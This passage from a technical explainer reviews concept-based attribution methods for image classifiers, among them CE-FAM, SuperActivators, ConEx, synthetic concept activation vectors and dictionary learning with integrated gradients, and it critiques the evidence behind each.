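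They then fit two simple linear models, one to estimate how much each patch raises the class output and the other to estimate how much it raises the conceptual sensitivity. The correlation between the two estimates across patches measures whether the patches that matter for the class are also those associated with the concept. The Concept Dependency Score is this correlation multiplied by the conceptual sensitivity of the whole photograph.

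The second set of numbers doesn't necessarily show where the concept is, because conceptual sensitivity doesn't measure how much of the concept a picture contains. In the fence example, the output is linear, so the sensitivity is the same whichever patches are hidden, and the concept map would be blank even though the fence is striped. Saturation is a problem again, because the last step multiplies by a slope at a single point. If both the correlation and the sensitivity are negative, the score is positive, which is hard to interpret.

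There is little published evidence. Shukla and colleagues scored concepts from the zebra and basketball experiments of Schrouff and colleagues, but compared the results with TCAV instead of ICS and treated agreement with TCAV as a success. They write that "stripes" had the highest average score for zebras in ResNet and GoogLeNet, but in their table "grassland" scores 0.26 in both networks, compared with 0.23 and 0.17 for "stripes". In a third network, they name "grassland" as the stronger concept, but it scores 0.21 in the table and "stripes" scores 0.45.

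They also trained a smile detector on data in which women smiled more often than men, and tested whether its decisions depended on gender. As they expected, the average score was highest for smiling women, but it was only 0.013, compared with 0.004 for smiling men. They give no margin of error, and they call for more rigorous experiments and for user studies.

### Borrowing concepts from a vision-language model

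*CE-FAM* uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with written descriptions, instead of a CAV. CLIP converts a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, and the lists are similar if the phrase fits the picture. In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki attach a small network to the image classifier's feature maps and train it to reproduce CLIP's numbers for each picture. To score a concept such as "blue feather", they compare the network's output with CLIP's numbers for that phrase.

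They then produce the map much as Grad-CAM does for a class. They take the gradient of the concept's score with respect to each feature map, average it over the positions, and weight each feature map by its average. This gives one map per layer, and they choose the layer with the greatest influence on the concept's score.

Kuroki and Yamasaki calculate the concept's contribution to the class separately. They take the 20 feature maps most important for the concept, mask them one at a time and track the class probability. If the probability rises, the contribution is negative, so *CE-FAM* keeps evidence against a class, which *Visual-TCAV* discards. In one example, a network mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. The concept "yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and the network gave the right answer after the researchers covered the yellow regions.

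However, masking a feature map affects the whole picture at once. If both the zebra and the fence are striped, the map will probably show both, but the contribution won't show which one mattered. Kuroki and Yamasaki also had no correct values to compare the contributions with, so they could judge the contributions only from examples.

They tested the maps on photographs in which people had outlined the concepts. On their scale, 0 is what a random region would achieve and 1 is a perfect match, and they count a concept as located if its map scores above 0.5. For a broad set of objects, parts, colours and materials, ResNet50's best candidate map located the concept in only 15 per cent of cases. Two competing methods achieved 10 and 5 per cent. For ImageNet's own object classes, the figure was 74 per cent. Finding a bird is therefore much easier than finding its beak or a colour, but analysts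 mostly want to find concepts like beaks and colours.

### Why transformers are harder

All these maps depend on the assumption that the numbers at one position describe that part of the picture. This assumption is weaker in vision transformers because attention mixes information between patches. Many of these models make their prediction from an additional vector, the class token, which collects information from the patches. In such a model, the patch vectors no longer affect the prediction after the last layer, so integrated gradients applied there would be zero for every patch, and an analyst would have to use an earlier layer.

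*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) applies its own concept method to a transformer, ViT-B/16. The maps resembled a general heat map of the picture more than maps of separate parts. Deleting the concepts had almost no effect, with a score of 0.02. The paper presents this as a negative result and suggests working with the class token instead of the patches.

Even an ordinary heat map is ambiguous in these models. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists several places in a transformer from which software can take the features for Grad-CAM, and notes that each choice gives the map a different mathematical meaning. Two analysts who report "the Grad-CAM map" of the same prediction may therefore mean different things.

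*CE-FAM* arranges the patches of ViT-B/16 in a grid and treats them as feature maps. The resulting maps were at least as accurate as those for ResNet50, and located 78 per cent of ImageNet's objects and 19 per cent of the broader set of concepts. So attention doesn't erase information about position, at least for whole objects.

### Using only the strongest patches

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, studied how reliably individual patches match a concept by calculating the dot product between each patch's vector and a concept vector. They used CLIP and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a language model that also accepts pictures. Most patches that people had labelled as showing a concept were hard to distinguish from patches that didn't show it. Even in the best layer, only about 40 per cent of the labelled patches scored higher than 98 per cent of the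 patches from pictures without the concept.

A few patches, however, scored extremely high, and these were reliable. Goldberg and colleagues call them SuperActivators and explain them with a simplified model of attention. Let $s_i$ be the concept score of patch $i$. An attention unit devoted to the concept updates it to

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j , \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_m e^{\gamma s_i s_m}} ,$$

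where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. A patch with a high score pays more attention to other high-scoring patches, so it gains more. Take 100 patches, of which one scores 2, one scores 1 and the rest score 0, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. After one update the scores are about 2.36, 1.08 and 0.02. The gap between the two highest scores has grown by 28 per cent, and the gap below them by only 7 per cent. Over many layers, the top patches pull away from the rest, although the model predicts that the relative differences eventually even out again.

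A picture's highest-scoring patch helps to decide whether the picture contains a concept. With concept vectors from linear classifiers in the Llama model, this method gave an F1 score of 0.83 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, while asking the model directly gave 0.69. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) Results were usually best with a threshold that only the top 5 to 10 per cent of patches containing the concept could pass.

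Goldberg and colleagues locate the concept by averaging the vectors of a picture's SuperActivators and using this average in place of the general concept vector. An attribution method such as integrated gradients then shows which parts of the picture make the patches similar to this average. Across six datasets of pictures and text, the resulting maps were as good as or better than those made with the general concept vector in 96 per cent of the combinations they tried.

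The gains were modest, and a simpler map was sometimes better. The next table gives F1 scores for the overlap with regions people outlined, again for the Llama model and linear classifiers. The first column of scores uses only each patch's dot product with the concept vector.

| Dataset | Dot product only | Integrated gradients, concept vector | Integrated gradients, SuperActivators |
|---|---|---|---|
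| CLEVR (artificial scenes) | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| COCO | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Pascal | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

On CLEVR and COCO, the dot product alone beat integrated gradients with either target and used a fraction of the computation. On Pascal, another collection of photographs, and OpenSurfaces, which has pictures of materials and surfaces, integrated gradients was clearly better. The more elaborate map isn't always more accurate, so an analyst should check both on a few pictures where the concept's region is known.

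These maps show where a transformer detects a concept but, unlike *Visual-TCAV*, don't connect the concept to a class output. Elisha and colleagues describe localised concept explanations for transformers as an open challenge.

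## Can the hand-labelled concept images be replaced?

ICS and *Visual-TCAV* both use pictures that a person has collected for each concept. Researchers have tried three substitutes: pictures from an image generator, concepts that language and segmentation models find in ordinary photographs, and directions that an algorithm extracts from the network's activations without any concept labels. All three save labour but still require human judgement.

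### Pictures from an image generator

When De Santis and colleagues used generated concept images for *Visual-TCAV*, they made 200 per concept with Stable Diffusion and still had to review them by hand. In *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models*, Campi, De Santis and colleagues (2025) automated this review with a model that discards images containing errors or artefacts. They compared the synthetic CAVs with CAVs from real photographs and concluded that generated images can produce faithful CAVs, particularly for simpler concepts such as textures.

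The next table shows the cosine similarity between the synthetic and real CAVs, where 1 means the same direction. Campi and colleagues list the values for 34 concepts, and the last row gives their mean. For the "fine-tuned" column, they first trained the generator further on a few real pictures of the concept.

| Concept | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.5, fine-tuned | XL 1.0 | XL Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
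| Striped | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Pen | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Fin | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Honeycombed | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Cloister | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mean of 34 concepts | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

How well generated images can replace real ones depends more on the concept than on the generator. Textures did slightly better than objects on average, but "striped", the standard example in this field, did rather badly without fine-tuning. If the difference between the CAVs were random error, an ICS based on the CAV with a similarity of 0.48 would be 23 per cent of the score from the real one. Different samples of real taxi signs gave CAVs with a similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.46 to 0.67 between CAVs from generated and real images. Fine-tuning helps with many concepts, but someone has to find real pictures for it.

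Newer generators don't seem to have closed the gap. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 41 concepts and four convolutional networks. The average similarity was 0.54 for Flux 1.1 and GPT-Image-1, and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. For "cast iron" it was between 0.16 and 0.31. The two studies used different concepts and networks, so the lower averages don't mean the newer generators are worse.

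Generated pictures can also make a CAV look more reliable than it is. Astolfi and colleagues repeatedly sampled two separate sets of pictures of the same concept and compared the resulting CAVs. CAVs from two generated sets always agreed better than CAVs from two real sets of the same size, probably because the generated pictures were less varied. Checking a CAV by resampling generated pictures would therefore give a reassuring result even if the CAV differs greatly from one based on real photographs.

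To find out how much this affects explanations, the researchers recalculated *Visual-TCAV* scores with the synthetic CAVs. The scores changed by about 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers used GPT-Image-1 to edit the concept out of the test pictures, the scores from the real CAVs fell by 0.03 on average. Replacing the concept images thus changed the scores about as much as removing the concept from the test pictures. This comparison is rough, because the first average ignores the direction of the change, while rises and falls cancel in the second. With the synthetic CAVs, removing the concept lowered the scores by only about half as much as with the real ones.

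None of these results shows which CAV is correct. A CAV made from real photographs of horses may partly represent pasture. A generator could help to avoid this, because an analyst can request horses on beaches and in car parks. For objects, Astolfi and colleagues instead requested the object "in its natural setting", though with few distractions. Whoever writes the prompt therefore influences what the CAV represents, much as whoever selects photographs does.

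### Concepts proposed by a language model

Other methods use models that connect text with images. *Text2Concept* (2023) learns a linear map from a classifier's features to those of CLIP, which lets an analyst compare a phrase directly with a picture. She still has to think of a phrase for the concept, but she needs no example pictures of it.

Elisha and colleagues automate this step too. Their method, ConEx, builds its CAVs in four steps:

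1. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class. For golden retrievers, the list includes "floppy ears", "thick tail" and "friendly expression".
2. GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, looks for each attribute in photographs of the class. It returns a mask of the region, or nothing if it doesn't find the attribute.
3. Two filters remove unsuitable concepts. GroundedSAM must find the concept in at least 15 per cent of the photographs, and the masks must overlap with the outline of the whole object by at least 20 per cent.
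4. For each remaining concept, ConEx takes 100 masked regions that show it and 100 that show other concepts. The CAV is the difference between their average activations, in the last convolutional layer for convolutional networks.

In step 4, the network processes only the region inside the mask, so the CAV should contain less of the background than one from whole images. Masking seems to help, since CAVs from masked regions had an average similarity of 0.68 to the activations of new regions showing the same concept, compared with 0.59 for CAVs from whole images.

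To explain a photograph, ConEx makes a concept map much as *Visual-TCAV* does and multiplies it by a map of the evidence for the class. It computes the evidence map with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead of integrated gradients. LRP starts with the network's output for the class and works backwards through the layers, dividing each unit's share of the output among the units that feed into it. Unlike integrated gradients, LRP needs no baseline or path.

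ConEx measures the concept's contribution separately. It blanks out the region where the concept map is above its own average and records the relative fall in the class probability:

$$c = \frac{p(x) - p(x \text{ without the region})}{p(x)} .$$

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the contribution is 0.33. The final heat map is the sum of all the concepts' maps, each weighted by its concept's contribution.

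This number reflects everything in the blanked-out region, not just the concept. If the map for "yellow beak" also covers the eyes, blanking out the region removes both. The threshold is also a problem because any uneven map has positions above its average, so ConEx can blank out a region where it hardly detects the concept.

### How well ConEx works

Elisha and colleagues tested the final heat maps by revealing or deleting a photograph's pixels in order of importance and tracking the network's output. The table shows the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet.

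| Method | Revealing pixels (higher is better) | Deleting pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.1 | 8.5 |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 58.0 | 9.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.8 | 12.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.1 | 11.5 |

ConEx also came first with the other networks and datasets, usually by about one point. LRP may not be essential to this result. When the researchers replaced it with iterated integrated attributions, a method related to integrated gradients, the score for revealing pixels fell by only 0.25. They did not try plain integrated gradients.

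These tests evaluate the whole heat map, so they don't show whether a single concept's contribution is correct. FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures, allows a more direct test because researchers can remove a beak or a tail and measure how the logit changes. Elisha and colleagues compared these changes with each method's attributions for the same parts. ConEx scored 0.64, the best of six methods. The score is $(1 + \rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation, so 0.64 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.28. The researchers supplied the five bird parts as concepts, so this test doesn't cover the attributes that GPT-4o proposes.

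For vision transformers, ConEx makes CAVs by averaging the middle-layer vectors of the patches inside each mask. It uses these CAVs to describe whole classes, but not to make heat maps. They matched new regions less well, with an average similarity of 0.53 in ViT-Base.

### Errors of the helper models

With ConEx, nobody has to collect concept images, but GPT-4o and GroundedSAM make errors. If GroundedSAM often outlines the whole head instead of the beak, the "beak" CAV will represent heads. The check on new regions can't reveal this error, because GroundedSAM outlined those regions too. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that the masks can be imprecise and warn that social biases in the language model could appear in the explanations.

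A more serious problem is that GPT-4o proposes attributes without examining the network. Its list reflects what people write about golden retrievers, but the network may recognise them by something else. The filters make this worse. Pasture hardly overlaps with the outline of a horse, so it adds little to coverage, and a watermark on 5 per cent of a class's photographs fails the frequency filter. An analyst who suspects that a network relies on pasture or watermarks wants the explanation to include them, whereas Elisha and colleagues suggest that explanations based on coherent, human-aligned concepts may reduce the influence of such spurious correlations.

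People also chose the thresholds. Elisha and colleagues found 1,022 ImageNet concepts when they raised both thresholds to 40 per cent, and 5,835 when they lowered them to 5 and 10 per cent. (For the standard thresholds, the paper gives 3,602 in one place and 4,602 in another.) Both changes made the heat maps less accurate in the pixel tests. Using these tests to choose thresholds for a heat map is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the list contains every concept the network uses.

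### Dividing an activation among learned directions

The third approach takes its concepts from the network itself. An algorithm collects the activations of many pictures, often of a single class, and looks for a limited set of directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ from which it can approximately rebuild every activation:

$$a = \sum_i u_i v_i + r .$$

The coefficient $u_i$ is the amount of direction $i$ in the picture, and the residual $r$ is the part of the activation that the directions don't reproduce. This is called dictionary learning, and the set of directions is the dictionary. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that several earlier methods for finding concepts follow this scheme with different rules:

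- K-means clustering represents each activation by a single direction.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) makes the directions perpendicular.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers, so concepts can only add to each other.
- Sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks, allow only a few coefficients to differ from zero.

Fel and colleagues then apply attribution methods to the coefficients. For integrated gradients, they start with all the coefficients at zero and raise them together to their actual values. If $\hat a = \sum_i u_i v_i$ is the rebuilt activation, the attribution to direction $i$ is

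$$\varphi_i = u_i \int_0^1 \nabla h(\alpha \hat a) \cdot v_i \; d\alpha .$$

As in ICS, an amount multiplies an average slope. But ICS measures the amount by the displacement along the CAV, while this formula uses the coefficient. When two directions overlap, displacement counts the shared part twice, whereas the coefficients divide the activation between them. The attributions therefore add up:

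$$\sum_i \varphi_i = \Big(\int_0^1 \nabla h(\alpha \hat a)\, d\alpha\Big) \cdot \hat a = h(\hat a) - h(0) .$$

The change in output for the real activation is then

$$h(a) - h(0) = \sum_i \varphi_i + \big(h(a) - h(\hat a)\big) .$$

The final term is the effect of the reconstruction error. It is zero if the directions reconstruct the activation perfectly, and completeness then holds exactly. ICS can't guarantee this for hand-chosen CAVs. The coefficients also address the distractor problem described earlier, where measuring the amount of a concept and measuring the slope required two different vectors.

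### The same direction in two dictionaries

The two-number network $h(a) = \sigma(2a_1 + a_2)$ shows the difference. Suppose the image's activation is $(1.25, 0.5)$, so the probability again rises by 0.453 from the baseline $(0, 0)$. The table shows how this rise is divided under two pairs of directions. Both pairs reconstruct the activation exactly.

| Directions | Coefficients | Attributions | Sum | Sum of the ICS scores |
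|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | 1.25 and 0.5 | 0.377 and 0.075 | 0.453 | 0.453 |
| $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.75 and 0.707 | 0.226 and 0.226 | 0.453 | 0.773 |

The attributions add up in both rows, while the ICS scores add up only for the perpendicular pair. However, the attribution to $(1, 0)$ falls from 0.377 to 0.226 when only the other direction changes, while its ICS stays at 0.377. The attribution to a learned direction therefore depends on the rest of the dictionary. Satisfying completeness doesn't establish that a dictionary is right, because any dictionary that rebuilds the activation satisfies it.

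Reconstruction errors can be large in practice. Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on ten ImageNet classes, using 16,000 images per class. The results for the last layer of ResNet50 were:

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of coefficients at zero | Instability across samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

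Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise. PCA reconstructs the activations slightly better, but it finds rather different directions in each sample of images. If the error is defined in the usual way, the residual with NMF is still more than half as long as the activation.

A long residual doesn't always have a large effect on the output. If the dictionary for the two-number example contains only the diagonal direction, it rebuilds $(1.25, 0.5)$ as $(0.875, 0.875)$. The relative error is 0.39, but the attribution is 0.432, which leaves only 0.020 of the rise unexplained. A short residual could have a large effect if the network is very sensitive to its direction. The analyst should therefore report $h(a) - h(\hat a)$ for each prediction, which she can calculate by running the real and rebuilt activations through the rest of the network.

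### What the optimality result covers

Fel and colleagues recommend extracting the concepts from the last layer before the logits. They prove that integrated gradients is optimal there on three standard tests, which remove or insert concepts and measure the change in the logit. In this layer the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so setting a coefficient to zero lowers the logit by exactly

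$$\varphi_i = u_i\, (v_i \cdot w),$$

where $w$ holds the weights for the class. An appendix to the paper gives half this value for integrated gradients, which can't be right, because the attributions would then add up to only half the change. The factor is the same for every concept, so the ranking and the proof don't depend on it.

The proof also covers three simpler methods, including one that sets each coefficient to zero and measures the change in the logit. The slope is constant in this layer, so integrating along a path adds nothing. The proof concerns the logit of the rebuilt activation, so it doesn't show that the directions are meaningful or that the residual is harmless. Integrated gradients could be more useful in earlier layers, where the slope varies, but the researchers' tests found the attributions less faithful there.

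Because the method scores individual pictures, the researchers could study single mistakes. They extracted concepts for the class "lemon" and found the one with the highest attribution in each picture. The texture of the peel ranked highest in 90 per cent of the pictures. When "pile of round, yellow objects" ranked highest, the network was right only 40 per cent of the time. The network also mistook an orange for a lemon because of the peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape.

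### From one layer to the next

The scheme also works between layers. *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents Generalized Integrated Gradients, which measures how much a concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later one.

The researchers take the activation at one grid position from each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They favour positions that contributed more to the output, because random positions would mostly show background. A clustering algorithm then finds eight times as many directions as the layer has feature maps, or 16,384 in the last block of ResNet50. The directions come from all 1,000 classes together, so two similar bird classes can share a direction.

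Let $u_{p,q}$ be the coefficient of concept $q$ at position $p$, and let $y_t$ be the later layer's activation along the direction of concept $t$, added up over its positions. The contribution of $q$ to $t$ is

$$\mathrm{GIG}(q \to t) = \sum_p u_{p,q} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial u_{p,q}}\, d\alpha ,$$

where all the coefficients of the earlier layer again rise together from zero. For a class, the class probability takes the place of $y_t$. By the same argument as before, the contributions of all the earlier concepts add up to the change in $y_t$, apart from the reconstruction error. The later concepts can overlap, however. Part of what the formula counts towards "dog nose" may also count towards "dog face".

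Each term of the sum belongs to one position, so the striped fence beside a plain horse in the earlier example gets no credit for "zebra", as with *Visual-TCAV*.

Evidence for the method is thin. The researchers removed the concepts of one layer in order of their contribution to a concept in the next selected layer. The later concept weakened much faster than when they removed concepts in random order. But random order is a weak baseline, and the researchers didn't compare the method with plain gradients. The test used only 20 photographs and one network, ResNet50.

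Integrated gradients can also be applied to sparse autoencoders in language models, because the derivation doesn't depend on what the network processes. These autoencoders break down the activation of each token (a word or part of a word) instead of each image position. The analyst can start from the coefficients for a second, altered prompt instead of from zero. The attributions then add up to the difference between the outputs for the two rebuilt activations, and the residuals of both prompts account for the rest of the difference between the prompts' original outputs.

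### Naming the directions

A learned direction has no name, unlike a hand-made CAV, for which people choose a concept before collecting pictures. People have to look at the pictures afterwards and guess what they have in common. Fel and colleagues looked at the image crops with the highest coefficients and chose names such as "lemon wedge shape". The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes a method that finds concepts by dividing pictures of a class into segments, and notes that a person has to inspect the results.

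Naming a concept can be difficult. In *Decompose the Model*, the best example of one important concept in an explanation for a foxhound was a folded human arm. The researchers called the concept "rounded cone" only after looking at more examples and a map of it. In an explanation for a junco, a small bird, the best example of another concept was a girl's head, and they named the concept "round head". Someone who sees only the names would not know how uncertain they are.

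Elisha and colleagues tested how well people understand such concepts. They showed 58 participants concepts from ConEx, ACE and MCD. ACE and MCD find concepts without labels, and MCD can represent a concept with several directions instead of one.

| Method | Concepts that participants recognised | Correct matches with a highlighted region |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 70% | 72% |
| MCD | 62% | 34% |
| ACE | 50% | 58% |

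Participants chose from five candidates for each region, so picking one at random would be correct 20 per cent of the time. ConEx did better in the comparison, as one would expect because its concepts begin as phrases, but the study covered only five classes, and participants still failed to recognise 30 per cent of the ConEx concepts.

The easiest directions to interpret aren't always the most faithful ones. *Decompose the Model* compared directions from a sparse autoencoder with directions from clustering in the last stage of ResNet50. The autoencoder's directions restored the network's output better, but the researchers, judging by eye, found its concepts more ambiguous.

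The concept a user wants to know about may also be missing. Fel and colleagues give the example of a set of dog pictures that all show the dog's head. The head hardly contributes to the differences between pictures, so PCA may miss it. A rare feature may also be missed, because leaving it out hardly increases the average reconstruction error. The network may still have relied on that feature in the one picture the user asks about.

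Sometimes the concept is divided among several directions, for example one for stripes on the flank and another for stripes on the legs. The analyst can add up their attributions, but she has to decide which directions count as "striped". If none does, "striped" has no score of its own, and any evidence from stripes is counted under directions with other names or in the residual. To score stripes directly, she would have to collect pictures of them again.
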